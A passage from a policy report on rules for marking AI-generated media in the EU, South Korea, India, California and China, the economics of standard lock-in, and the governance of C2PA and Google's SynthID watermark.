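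Signatories can now rely on the Code anywhere in the EU, and regulators will mainly check whether they keep to it. A company that hasn't signed must show each authority that asks, case by case, that its own method is adequate. The Commission warns that such companies may get more requests for information and need to compare their measures with the Code's.

Authorities may also reduce a fine because of adherence. Jarovsky puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million. Small and mid-sized companies face the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €5 million would pay at most €150,000. Large companies therefore have the strongest incentive to sign, although a small one may value the ready-made instructions more.

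Signing the Code does not guarantee that a company complies, and authorities can still investigate. A company also cannot choose which of the Code's commitments to accept. For example, a provider with an excellent watermark but no signed metadata must add the metadata, qualify through the route for other techniques, or stay outside the Code.

The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the transparency rules on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. This grace period did not cover deployers, who had to label deepfakes from August. Companies do not have to mark content they made available before then. Because the marking duty has applied to older systems only since 2 December,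 regulators have had very little time to test what the four requirements mean in a real case.

### South Korea and India

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, gives companies some choice in how they mark AI output. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users that they are using it and identify the output as AI-generated, with a clearer notice for realistic fakes. For much other output, a machine-readable mark can be enough if the company also informs the user. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

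India specifies in more detail what a mark should contain. It amended its rules for internet intermediaries on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect ten days later. They cover realistic synthetic images, sound and video, but not routine editing. Services that let people create such material must label it prominently and, as far as technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism, including a unique identifier.

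Large social platforms must ask users whether the material they upload is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools, and label the material if it is. A platform that knowingly allows violations can lose its protection from liability for users' posts. Platforms therefore have a strong reason to label material when in doubt, which leaves users to deal with any authentic material wrongly labeled synthetic.

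India's draft rules from October 2025 would have required labels to cover at least 10% of a picture, or the first 10% of an audio clip. The government dropped the figure after industry objected. It kept the word "permanent" to describe the metadata, although any metadata can be removed.

### California

California's AI Transparency Act, which became law in September 2024, applies to companies whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users. It covers images, sound and video but not text. Companies must offer users a visible label and put a hidden disclosure in every output. The hidden disclosure must convey the company's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. This is far more information than the EU Code requires in metadata. Companies must also provide a free public detection tool. The penalty for each violation is $5,000.

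Fábrega and colleagues point out that a watermark may not be able to hold all the required information. The Act largely avoids this problem by letting the disclosure link to a permanent web page, so the watermark could hold just a short number that leads there. The Act also requires the disclosure to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", which the Microsoft team considers infeasible. This requirement applies only "to the extent it is technically feasible", so a court would probably not demand the impossible, but it would still have to decide how difficult removal must be.

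An amendment, AB 853, became law in October 2025. It moved the start of these duties from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the same day the EU's duties start, and extended the Act to other parts of the chain.

From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must check the content they distribute for provenance data. These platforms are social networks, file-sharing sites, mass-messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. They must tell users when the data reliably indicates that content came from an AI system or a camera, and let users inspect the data. They may not knowingly remove the data where keeping it is technically feasible. From the same date, sites that host AI models for download may not knowingly offer systems that fail to add the required disclosures.

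From 1 January 2028, makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must build a hidden disclosure into new devices and switch it on by default, though users can turn it off. This requirement is the most unusual part of the law because it marks authentic media, so it could reduce the liar's dividend, which marking AI output alone cannot do.

California's requirements apply first to AI companies, then to platforms, which must read the signatures those companies produce, and finally to camera makers. This order makes sense because signing pictures and reading signatures are each of little use without the other.

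AB 853 ties the duties of platforms and device makers to "widely adopted" specifications from an established standards-setting body, but it names neither a specification nor a body. C2PA is the obvious candidate, although it is debatable whether an industry coalition counts as an established standards-setting body. The wording also favours whichever standard already leads in adoption. A platform that strips SEAL signatures would break no rule unless SEAL became widely adopted, and stripping them makes wide adoption harder to achieve.

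In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two other California laws on deepfakes. The judge ruled that the first, which made large platforms remove or label deceptive election content, conflicted with a federal law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts. The second, a ban on deceptive election deepfakes, was struck down on free-speech grounds. AB 853 looks easier to defend, since it requires platforms to pass on information that a file already contains, not to judge whether speech is deceptive. But it still compels companies to tell users something. The federal government could also bring a case, since President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

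### China

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, along with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. The measures require "explicit" labels, which people can see or hear, and "implicit" labels in a file's metadata. Under the standard, the height of a picture label's text must be at least 5% of the picture's shorter side. An audio label can be speech or a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code.

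The standard defines a metadata field called AIGC and the entries in it. These entries record whether the content is AI-generated, which company produced it, which platform distributed it, and the identification number each assigned to it. Companies can use additional reserved entries for security data such as a signature.

A basic AIGC label does not have to be signed, so it has the same weaknesses as the unsigned IPTC field. The measures forbid people to remove or forge labels maliciously. They encourage watermarks but do not require them.

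Platforms must check uploads for the metadata and then apply one of three labels. If the metadata contains an AIGC label, the platform labels the content as AI-generated. If the metadata is missing but the uploader says that AI made the content, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds only other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated. Using three labels is more honest than using a single "AI" label because it shows viewers roughly how strong the evidence is.

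Users can ask an AI company for content without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it. The company must then keep records of the request for at least six months. Together with China's rules on real-name registration, these records and the item numbers could help the authorities trace content back to a person. Such tracing might help catch a fraudster, but participants in the Canadian workshop feared it when they imagined a government running a provenance system.

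### Where legal wording misses the technology

Fábrega and colleagues analysed 43 US and EU bills and laws from January 2022 to early January 2025. Only seven had passed, including the AI Act and California's original Act. The study therefore mainly shows how legislators drafted their first attempts, and it predates both the EU Code and AB 853.

Five of the bills used the word "watermark" without defining it. A Pennsylvania bill called it a mark "placed on" an AI-generated image and required it to cover 30% of the content at no less than 50% opacity. That describes a large visible stamp, but most engineers would take "watermark" to mean a hidden signal.

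Fourteen bills required some kind of hidden mark, but only two, both Californian, mentioned a way to detect it. Read literally, the other twelve would allow a watermark that nobody could detect.

Every bill that put the duty on AI companies also required marks on all of a model's output, which is sometimes impossible. For example, a model asked for a single vowel has only five possible answers, too few to carry a watermark. Article 50(2) has the same flaw if one ignores its reference to technical feasibility, but the Code's 200-token threshold and the guidelines' exemption for short outputs fix it in practice.

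Ten documents mentioned robustness, always in general terms, and none mentioned any other technical property. A mark could therefore satisfy them even if a forger could copy it onto an offensive image to discredit an AI company. The EU Code is better here too, because it tells signatories to test their marks against copying as well as removal.

Seven bills prohibited people from removing marks, but only Ohio's applied solely to those who intended to conceal that AI had made the content. Under the other six, someone who compressed a picture or a researcher who tested a watermark's strength might have broken the law. The EU Code avoids this problem by having companies forbid only intentional tampering with metadata, with exceptions for purposes such as security audits and research.

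### Neutral wording, outside standards and state formats

None of the 43 documents names a particular technology in law, except as an example. Fábrega and colleagues approve of this because a law that names a technology can become outdated. China's standard takes the opposite approach. The table shows where each of the five sets of rules stands.

| Place | What the rules fix | Who settles the technique | Start dates |
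|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Four general requirements | Independent experts, through the Code, or the company itself | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems |
| South Korea | A notice and a mark | Mostly the company | 22 January 2026 |
| India | A prominent label and an embedded identifier | Mostly the company | 20 February 2026 |
| California | The facts that a mark must convey | The AI company for its own marks; standards bodies for platforms and devices | 2 August 2026 for AI companies; 2027 for platforms; 2028 for devices |
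| China | The design of labels and the metadata field | The state | 1 September 2025 |

Neutral wording lets companies replace a method as soon as someone breaks it, without waiting for legislators. It also leaves them unsure what complies, and few want to risk being the first to be fined. They look for guidance on what is enough, which in the EU comes from the Code's drafters. The EU's approach still seems the best of the three, because officials and experts can tighten a code faster than a parliament can amend a law. But it will only be better in practice if someone adds minimum scores to the Code.

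A law that refers to outside standards adopts a format that engineers have already built into products and that works across borders, along with the format's faults. Because C2PA leaves revocation checks optional, a Californian platform in 2027 could follow the specification fully and still tell users that the faked Nikon image came from a camera. A court might find that such data does not "reliably" indicate anything, but the platform would have a good defence. A change to the specification may also change what the law requires.

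A format set by the state is the easiest requirement to enforce. An inspector can open a file and see within seconds whether it has the AIGC field, whereas nobody can check that quickly whether a watermark is "robust". The field also takes little work for a small developer to add. But the inspector learns only that the label was present in that copy, not whether it is true or will survive the next upload.

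National formats can also invalidate other provenance marks. Chinese platforms must write their own details into a file's metadata. If the file has a C2PA manifest whose hard binding covers that part of the file, the new entry breaks the binding, and a photograph that a newspaper properly signed could then fail verification abroad. The platform could prevent this by recording the change in a new signed manifest, but the Chinese rules do not require it to.

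## Why can early participants settle which standard wins?

California's law ties platforms' duties to "widely adopted" specifications, and the EU Code calls for metadata that follows an established standard. Early adopters' choices matter a great deal under such rules, because a small lead is often enough to attract a standard's next users. Economists have studied this process since the 1980s, mostly in typewriters, video recorders and nuclear reactors.

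### Why users follow one another

A product has network effects when each user benefits from other people using it. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, distinguish direct effects from indirect ones. The effect is direct for telephones, because a telephone is more useful when more people have one. It is indirect for computers, because programmers write more software for a type of computer that many people buy. Signed media records mostly have indirect effects, because a newsroom benefits from other newsrooms signing their media only if that leads browsers and platforms to read the signatures.

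In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer will pay *r* + *v*(*y*) for a product, where *r* is what the product is worth to that buyer on its own and *v*(*y*) is the extra value of belonging to a network of expected size *y*. Buyers have to choose before they know how big each network will be, and an outcome is an equilibrium only if their expectations prove right. Several outcomes can meet this condition. If buyers expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product and it will dominate, even though the same firms with the same costs might have shared the market if buyers had expected that. An endorsement can therefore change the outcome before anyone has learned much about the product.

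The model also predicts that firms with large networks or strong reputations will tend to oppose compatibility, even when society would benefit, because it lets rivals share their advantage. Firms with small networks will tend to favour it, sometimes even when its costs exceed its benefits. A regulator should therefore be wary of either group's arguments about compatibility.

Network effects can also leave everyone waiting. Suppose two camera makers would each gain 3 units if both added signatures, but a maker that did so alone would lose 2. Going first is worth the risk only if the other is more than 40% likely to follow. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1985 that when firms are unsure of each other's preferences, each may wait for the other even though both would benefit from the change. If one firm is keen enough to start, the others may follow.

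Waiting is more likely when people already use an older standard. The first people to switch suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else, so nobody switches. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, call this "excess inertia". They also describe the opposite problem, "excess momentum", in which newcomers adopt a new standard too readily because they ignore the harm to people still using the old one. A newspaper with ten years of signed photographs would be harmed in this way if browsers stopped reading its format.

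### A race between two standards

The economist W. Brian Arthur built a simple model of such a contest in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Users arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology is also more useful to everyone the more people have already chosen it. Nobody can switch later.

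Suppose each user prefers their favourite by 4 units and gains 0.5 for each other user of the standard they choose. If A has *n*<sub>A</sub> users and B has *n*<sub>B</sub>, someone who prefers B compares these two payoffs:

- A: 0.5*n*<sub>A</sub>
- B: 4 + 0.5*n*<sub>B</sub>

A is the better choice when 0.5(*n*<sub>A</sub> − *n*<sub>B</sub>) is more than 4, which means A leads by more than 8 users. Once A leads by 9, every new arrival chooses it, including those who prefer B, and each one increases the lead. The same happens in reverse if B gets 9 ahead.

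Before that point, the lead follows a random walk, rising or falling by one with equal probability at each arrival. If A leads by *k*, its chance of winning is (9 + *k*)/18, and the contest lasts another 81 − *k*² arrivals on average.

| A's lead | Chance that A wins | Average number of arrivals until the outcome is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 81 |
| 3 | 67% | 72 |
| 6 | 83% | 45 |
| 8 | 94% | 17 |
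| 9 | 100% | 0 |

There is a one in eight chance that the first three users all prefer A, and if they do, A's probability of winning rises from a half to two thirds. The order in which the first 80 or so users arrive may settle which standard a million people later use. This is an example of path dependence, which *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) defines as a sequence of changes in which remote events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the outcome.

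The worse standard can win. Suppose people who prefer A do so by only 1 unit, while those who prefer B still do so by 4. Users as a group would be better off if everyone chose B. A's supporters now choose B once it leads by 3, but B's supporters don't choose A until it leads by 9, so B wins three times out of four, and A, the worse standard, wins the rest.

Early chance events mainly decide which standard wins when preferences are almost evenly split. With the original payoffs, if 60% of arrivals prefer A rather than 50%, A wins more than 97% of the time.

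### What breaks the result

Lock-in depends on strong network gains. If each additional user is worth 0.05 units instead of 0.5, B's supporters keep choosing B until A leads by more than 80 users. Gains may also level off so that nobody benefits from having more than six fellow users. With each user worth 0.5 units, the network is then worth at most 3, which cannot outweigh a preference of 4, so both standards survive.

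Converters, such as a detector that reads several companies' marks, also weaken lock-in, because they give users of one standard some of the benefits of the other. If a converter passes on a share *c* of those benefits, A needs a lead of more than 8/(1 − *c*) to win over B's supporters. A converter that passes on three quarters of them raises the threshold from 8 to 32, and with a perfect converter no lead is large enough.

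Users in Arthur's model also cannot change their first choice. If switching is easy, people can correct an early mistake, although someone who switches alone still gives up the larger network. In media authentication, how hard it is to switch varies a lot. The maker of a checking tool can add a second format with a software update, but a camera maker that has built signing keys into its hardware may have to wait for its next camera model.

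The model fits signed records better than watermarks. A signature in an unpopular format is of little use because few tools can check it. An AI company can use its own watermark and offer its own detector even if no other company adopts the same technique, which may be why C2PA's list includes 44 watermarking algorithms. But people who check pictures don't want to run a separate detector for each watermark, so network effects still apply to detectors.

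### Do inferior standards really lock in?

The most famous example is the QWERTY keyboard. David estimates that there were little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s, when rival designs were appearing. Touch typing arrived later that decade, and its teachers adapted it to QWERTY from the start. David identifies three conditions that then locked the layout in:

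- typists and machines had to match;
- the system became cheaper for each user as more people adopted it;
- typists could not easily relearn their skill.

Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so they adapted the machines to the typists. David calls QWERTY "the wrong system", citing US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days.

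The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged that evidence in 1990. Their 1995 paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, argued that people use "path dependence" for three claims. The mildest is that early choices last, which may do no harm. A stronger one is that an early choice can turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known at the time. The strongest is that people get stuck with a worse option even though someone knew, or could have known, of a better one that was feasible. Only this last claim implies that the market made an avoidable mistake.

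Liebowitz and Margolis think markets rarely settle on a worse technology, because anyone who spots the mistake can make money by fixing it. The owner of a better technology can subsidise its first users and recover the cost from later ones. In an example they take from Arthur, technology A pays the first adopter 10 and technology B pays only 4, but B becomes better as more people join. Arthur's adopters all choose A. With 100 expected adopters, they calculate, an owner of A could profitably spend up to 1,450 on attracting them, but an owner of B could spend up to 2,090 and outbid A's owner.

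The main historical case is the contest between two video formats, Betamax and VHS. Sony launched Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA began selling VHS machines there in the summer of 1977, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax despite Sony's early lead. The picture technology was similar, but VHS used a larger cassette that could record for longer, and buyers wanted to tape whole films and football games.

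Laboratory evidence also casts doubt on lock-in. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 study in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran experimental markets and found none that stayed stuck with an inferior product. They concluded that this kind of lock-in was mainly a theoretical worry. But switching away from a bad standard is easy in a short experiment, since nobody has spent years learning to type or building an archive.

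Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger case that markets rarely settle on a standard known to be worse. Even so, early events can decide between standards of similar quality, and therefore which companies profit. Early adopters can also commit everyone to a standard with a flaw that nobody has found yet. The first formal analysis of C2PA appeared five years after the coalition formed, when cameras and phones were already using the specification.

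Liebowitz and Margolis's remedy also needs an owner who can charge later users. It works for a patented video format but less well for a royalty-free specification, although companies that sell compatible cameras or software may still pay to promote it. If moving to a better standard would cost too much to organise, Liebowitz and Margolis do not count keeping the old one as a mistake. But the move could be worthwhile if a government could organise it more cheaply than private buyers.

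Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) also limit their conclusion to private markets, writing that in "nonmarket contexts less is known". A standard that companies adopt because a law refers to it is partly a nonmarket case.

### Influence inside a committee

Companies often negotiate a standard before competing in the market. *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares this with market leadership, where one firm commits to a standard and others follow. Its theory predicts that committees take longer but are more likely to reach agreement. Early participants still have advantages when a standard is negotiated.

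Whoever writes the first draft of a standard decides what everyone else argues about. Anyone who joins later must persuade the group to reopen decisions it thought were settled, perhaps after a member has built a product around them. Büthe and Mattli, in *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts—and Nanotechnology*, find that the procedures of the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, reward early involvement. In their 2008 survey on international accounting standards, *Assessing the IASB*, overwhelming majorities of respondents called early involvement key. Those who stayed out often said they did not expect their comments to change the draft.

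Consensus rules also favour participants who can wait. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) models a committee in which each member sponsors a proposal and everyone must accept the winner. Members can offer concessions, such as cheaper patent licences, to win others over. If concessions are costly and winning is valuable, members hold out for their own technology and the talks last longer than they should.

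Simcoe tested this using data from 1993 to 2003 on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Simcoe measured commercial interest with the "suit-to-beard" ratio, based on the share of participants from the private sector. Committees with more private-sector participants might be slow for other reasons, so Simcoe compared standards with documents that the IETF published without endorsing them. Both went through the same publication process, but companies had less reason to fight over the unendorsed documents.

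Each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. Participation rose by 30 points during the 1990s, which implies a delay of 234 days, or about eight months. Proposals from academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer, and Simcoe interprets this as a sign that these authors were less able or less willing to make concessions. The comparison cannot rule out every other explanation. For example, commercially important standards may also have become technically harder over the decade.

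An extra eight months is harder on some participants than others. A large company can pay an engineer to keep attending, and if its product is already on sale, it gains users while the committee argues. A small newsroom or a charity has neither advantage. Büthe and Mattli (2010) note in *Standards for global markets* that non-commercial interests tend to be under-represented in standards bodies. So a rule that gives everyone a veto is less equal than it looks, because only those who keep attending can use it.

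Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, describe such talks as a war of attrition. The delay has some value because the sponsor of a good proposal may hold out longer than the sponsor of a poor one, but choosing at random straight away can be better. They also consider letting a neutral outsider break deadlocks, even one who doesn't know which proposal is best. A government might be able to do this.

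How a country organises its standard-setting also matters, because ISO and IEC produce about 80% of international product standards and each accepts only one member per country. In *Setting International Standards* (2003), Mattli and Büthe argue that a firm's influence depends on how well its national system fits the international one. European countries typically have one national standards body, which can gather firms' views and present them early. The United States has many competing bodies, so American firms may learn of a proposal late or arrive with conflicting positions. Their later book, *The New Global Rulers*, concludes that timely information and a unified position matter more than a country's economic power.

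Their evidence includes a survey of firms in five countries in 2001 and 2002, in which 87% of American respondents and 95% of Europeans expected international bodies to set more of the standards in future. But when asked whether standards *should* be developed "first and foremost at the international level", most Europeans agreed, while Americans were almost evenly split. One would expect this difference if the system favoured European firms, but the survey measured firms' opinions of the system, not how often they won.

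American standards bodies had a simpler explanation. Each country has one vote on a final draft, and AICGS (2011), an institute for German-American studies, reports American complaints that Europeans increasingly voted as a block. Both explanations could be right, because votes matter most at the end of the process, whereas good organisation helps a country shape the draft before the vote.

World Trade Organization rules oblige members to base product regulations on international standards whenever possible. If a specification from an industry coalition such as C2PA becomes an ISO standard, governments have another reason to use it, even though the coalition does not vote by country and most governments may have had no part in writing it.

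### When should a government step in?

A government can unintentionally determine which technology dominates a market. When the US Navy chose light-water reactors and paid for much of their development, it wanted them for submarines. According to Cowan (1990), this support gave them such a head start that they also came to dominate civilian nuclear power, even though they were considered inferior to other designs. Similarly, a government that bought signing software to protect its own press photographs could inadvertently settle how AI companies disclose synthetic ones.

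The earlier a government acts, the more it can influence which standard wins, but the less it knows about which one is better. To illustrate this with Arthur's model, suppose one standard has a flaw that ordinary users can't see, so they still split evenly between the two. The government can buy five copies of whichever standard it thinks is better. At the start it has a 60% chance of judging correctly, and by the time one standard leads by six, it knows for certain which is better.

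| When the government buys | Chance that it picks the better standard | Chance that the better standard wins |
|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 50% |
| At the start | 60% | 56% |
| When one standard leads by 6 | 100% | 72% |
| When one standard leads by 19 | 100% | 50% |

Half the time, the standard that leads by 6 is the better one, and the government's purchases secure its victory. The other half of the time, the purchases cut the lead to 1 and give the better standard a 44% chance of winning. Overall, the better standard wins 72% of the time. Once the lead is 19, five purchases make no difference. In this example, the best policy is to wait for evidence but act before the lead becomes decisive. Real governments have a harder job because they don't know how big a lead is decisive.

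A late subsidy is also hard to set at the right level, a problem Arthur describes as policy on a "razor-edge". When B leads by 100 users, a subsidy of less than 46 units per user leads nobody to choose A. A subsidy of more than 54 leads everybody to choose A, including those who prefer B, and if the government keeps paying it, B loses its market.

A government can escape the dilemma with a neutral rule that describes what a standard must achieve and accepts any method that passes. It then doesn't have to predict which standard will win. For this to work, officials need a test whose result doesn't depend on market share, such as whether a validator rejects a signature made with a revoked certificate. Rival standards must still be mature enough to test. The tools that read marks must also accept every format that passes, because otherwise a small standard could qualify legally and still be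 useless.

When those conditions fail, a neutral rule just reinforces whichever standard is already ahead. California's "widely adopted" test does this explicitly. The EU Code does it less directly, because using the usual pair of marks is safer than trying to prove another technique is as good.

Ratifying the leading standard can still be worthwhile. The two camera makers in the earlier example would both gain from a law that made them add signatures at the same time, since neither would have to go first. If the available standards are about equally good, getting companies to stop waiting may matter more than finding the best one. But the government should ask for repairs before it refers to the standard in law, because the members of the group behind it will have less reason to make them afterwards. For C2PA, mandatory revocation checks would be a sensible first request.

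## Who has shaped the standards now in use?

Large AI companies have begun to share two marks, C2PA's signed manifests and the SynthID watermark. A committee of 11 organisations runs C2PA, and Google owns SynthID. Most of the newsrooms, photographers and archives that rely on these marks have little formal say over either.

### Who has a vote in C2PA

C2PA operates under the Joint Development Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that supplies standards groups with ready-made legal agreements. C2PA has three classes of member. The table combines the joining routes in C2PA (2025), the names in C2PA's *Membership* and the terms in the Joint Development Foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025).

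| Class | How to join | Yearly fee | Members | Vote when consensus fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | By invitation | $35,000 | 11 | In working groups and on the Steering Committee |
| General | By application | $5,000 | 37 | In working groups only |
| Contributor | Open | None | Several hundred | None |

Steering and General members must also hold a separate membership in the Linux Foundation. The Steering fee was $27,000 in an earlier version of the agreement.

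C2PA (2026) claims that more than 6,000 "members and affiliates" have live applications of Content Credentials. That figure matches the Content Authenticity Initiative's loose membership count, so it is weak evidence of C2PA's size.

C2PA's groups try to decide by consensus, which the agreement defines as general agreement without sustained opposition. The chair judges whether a group has reached consensus. If it hasn't, three quarters of the active voting members must agree. A working group drafts and approves each specification, and the Steering Committee decides at least 30 days later whether to adopt it. The committee also admits and expels members.

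If all 11 Steering members are active, a proposal needs nine votes, so any three members can block it. Seven of the 11 build generative AI tools: Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. The other four are the BBC, Sony, Truepic and the advertising group Publicis. The AI companies need two of these four to pass a change, but any three of the AI companies can block one. If compulsory revocation checks came to a vote, three votes against would keep them optional.

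The committee's membership has changed since it began. Of the six founders, Arm is now a General member and Intel a Contributor. Twitter had a seat by the time the Content Authenticity Initiative published *Announcing the C2PA Draft Specification* (2021), and "X", presumably the same company, is now a Contributor. Google joined the committee in February 2024 and Meta that September. TikTok moved up from General membership in July 2026, according to C2PA (2026). The same source names Clement Wolf, a director in Google's trust and safety division (ITIF's *Clement Wolf*), as the coalition's chair.

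Reports conflict on when OpenAI joined the committee. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* presented the seat as new in May 2026, but OpenAI's *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) dates it to 2024, and OpenAI is better placed to know. The new step in 2026 was that OpenAI's generator passed C2PA's conformance programme. OpenAI therefore had a vote on the specification for about two years before the EU's marking duty began.

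News organisations, whose needs prompted much of the early work, now have one seat on the committee, held by the BBC. The Associated Press, Bloomberg and the public broadcasters NHK (Japan) and WDR (Germany) are General members. Agence France-Presse, the German agency dpa and the New York Times are Contributors, so they can join discussions in the working groups open to them but cannot vote.

Some photographers think the coalition's priorities have moved away from them. In *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025), PetaPixel complained that the Initiative and its members had "basically stopped all progress" on signing new photos because they were concentrating on AI images. That was an exaggeration, since Google's Pixel 10, which signs the photos it takes, went on sale two months later. But AI companies now hold most of the seats, and regulators mostly ask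 for AI disclosure, so photographers' requests are unlikely to come first.

### Whose signatures count

A small firm can build C2PA tools without paying for the patents behind them. The earlier agreement, from the Joint Development Foundation, adopted the royalty-free terms of the World Wide Web Consortium, which writes many of the web's standards. Under these terms, members must license any patent that an implementer cannot avoid using. A member can exclude a patent by giving notice before the group adopts a draft, so the others have time to design around it. Under the newer agreement, members who leave are still bound by the patent promises they have already made.

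Getting a signature accepted is harder, because the certificate has to come from a listed issuer. C2PA used an interim trust list until it opened its conformance programme in June 2025. According to Quinn (2025), of the press standards body IPTC, C2PA planned to freeze the interim list on 1 January 2026. Nobody new could join after that, but certificates already on the list would work until they expired, and files signed with them before they expired would stay valid under the old rules.

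The official list is part of the conformance programme, which the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* likens to the schemes that certify Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices. Several parties now decide whether a signature counts:

- C2PA sets the security rules and admits products and certificate authorities.
- A certificate authority examines a product's evidence and issues its certificate, which records a security level.
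- The maker of a validator can accept additional issuers and chooses what to show the reader.

A small camera firm can apply without joining C2PA, but it has to sign a legal agreement, show that its product protects the signing key, and obtain a certificate from a listed authority. Much of the cost is the same however many cameras it sells. If the process cost $50,000 in staff time and fees, a company selling a million phones would spend 5 cents on each, while one selling 1,000 specialist cameras would spend $50 on each.

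A lone photographer can avoid all this by buying a conforming camera. But as Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up* explains, under the current trust model a manifest's signature attests only to the tool that made the manifest, in this case the camera. Photographers who sign with a certificate they made themselves get a manifest that is valid but not trusted.

Publishers have another route through IPTC's Origin Verified News Publisher List, which holds certificates that belong to real news organisations. Freelancers can benefit if a listed newspaper signs their picture on publication, but not when they post it independently. This matters because a missing C2PA record can itself count against a picture, as Kaye and Dixon point out in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (2025).

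Certificate companies have more influence over these rules than photographers do. Four of them (Cybertrust Japan, DigiCert, SSL and TrustAsia) are General members, so they can vote in the working groups that set requirements for a product they sell. Excluding them would probably make the rules worse, because their expertise is useful. The Photographic Society of America is a Contributor and has no vote. WITNESS, a human rights group that paid for General membership, is perhaps the closest thing to a voting representative for people who film with ordinary phones.

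### The complaints, and C2PA's answers

In a study for the European Commission, Fritz accused C2PA of designing its specification largely in private. C2PA replied to such criticism in September 2025 that every member can join its technical working group, take part in its calls and read its discussions. This is a fairly good answer, since anyone can join as a Contributor for free. C2PA also releases drafts for public review and lets non-members add watermarks and fingerprints to its list.

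The membership agreement forbids members to reveal unpublished material without permission. An outsider can read a finished draft but cannot easily find out who asked for a clause or who objected to it. This is a defect in the process for writing a specification that may end up in law. The Steering Committee could fix it by publishing minutes and votes.

C2PA answers the complaint about Adobe's power over certificates with its own trust list, open to any certificate authority that meets published requirements. But final authority passes to a committee on which Adobe has one of 11 votes. A rejected applicant would have to hope that validator makers accepted its certificate anyway.

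C2PA defends itself against criticism of its cost and complexity by saying that it reused proven technology. X.509 certificates have been in use for over 30 years, and PDF signatures also rely on them. That is a good argument about security, but it doesn't make certificates cheaper for a small newsroom.

C2PA's weakest reply is about outside scrutiny. It acknowledged that it had not requested any independent review of its specifications. It pointed to two public reviews by others, NIST's overview and the guidance from the NSA and its partners, but neither had tested whether the standard worked. The first formal analysis came seven months later and found serious problems. C2PA's members include some of the world's richest companies, so it could have paid for such an analysis sooner.

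### Is C2PA an ISO standard?

The Next Web reported in May 2026 that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had ratified C2PA's specification, but standards bodies' own records indicate that it had not.

C2PA told the World Wide Web Consortium in August 2024 that it had sent version 2.1 of its specification to ISO for fast-track approval (C2PA (2024)). ISO numbered the draft 22144 and circulated it to its members. In March 2025 the American information-science association ASIS&T recorded a "No" vote (ASIS&T, *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information*). Its objections were mild, mostly about outdated references to other standards. ISO counts votes by country, so the association's opinion could not decide the result. ASIS&T noted that a successful ballot would lead straight to publication.

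ISO 22144 still seems to be a draft. The German standards body DIN lists it as a committee draft on its project page, *Authenticity of information*, and that stage comes before the one on which ASIS&T voted. Most likely, the fast-track ballot failed or C2PA withdrew the draft, and the ISO subcommittee then returned to the ordinary, slower procedure. An American working group still exists to support ISO 22144, according to the PDF Association's *TC171 SC2 US WG13 Content Provenance*.

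Publication by ISO would help C2PA because trade rules push governments towards international standards, and because ISO would clearly count as the established standards-setting body that California's platform law calls for. The ISO process would also give national standards bodies a vote that they don't have inside C2PA. But ISO moves more slowly than C2PA, which reached version 2.4 while ISO was considering 2.1. A law that cited the ISO text could therefore require companies to follow an edition that C2PA had already replaced.

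### How rivals came to use Google's watermark

Google marked its own output with SynthID first and then offered the technique to others, without having to persuade a committee to adopt it. On 19 May 2026 OpenAI announced that it would add SynthID, alongside C2PA manifests, to images made with ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface. It extended this to audio on 31 July, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). By October, Google's public detector covered Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao.

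OpenAI got SynthID, a ready-made image watermark, 75 days before the EU's duty began for new systems. It had built its own marks before, including one for synthetic voices, and could presumably have built another. But only OpenAI's tool could have read a private watermark, whereas fact-checkers were already using SynthID to check pictures such as the fake Maduro photograph.

Google gained reach, since each company that adopts SynthID makes Google's detector more useful and SynthID more attractive to other companies. Google also gained evidence that its watermark could serve an industry, at a time when European regulators wanted marks to be interoperable.

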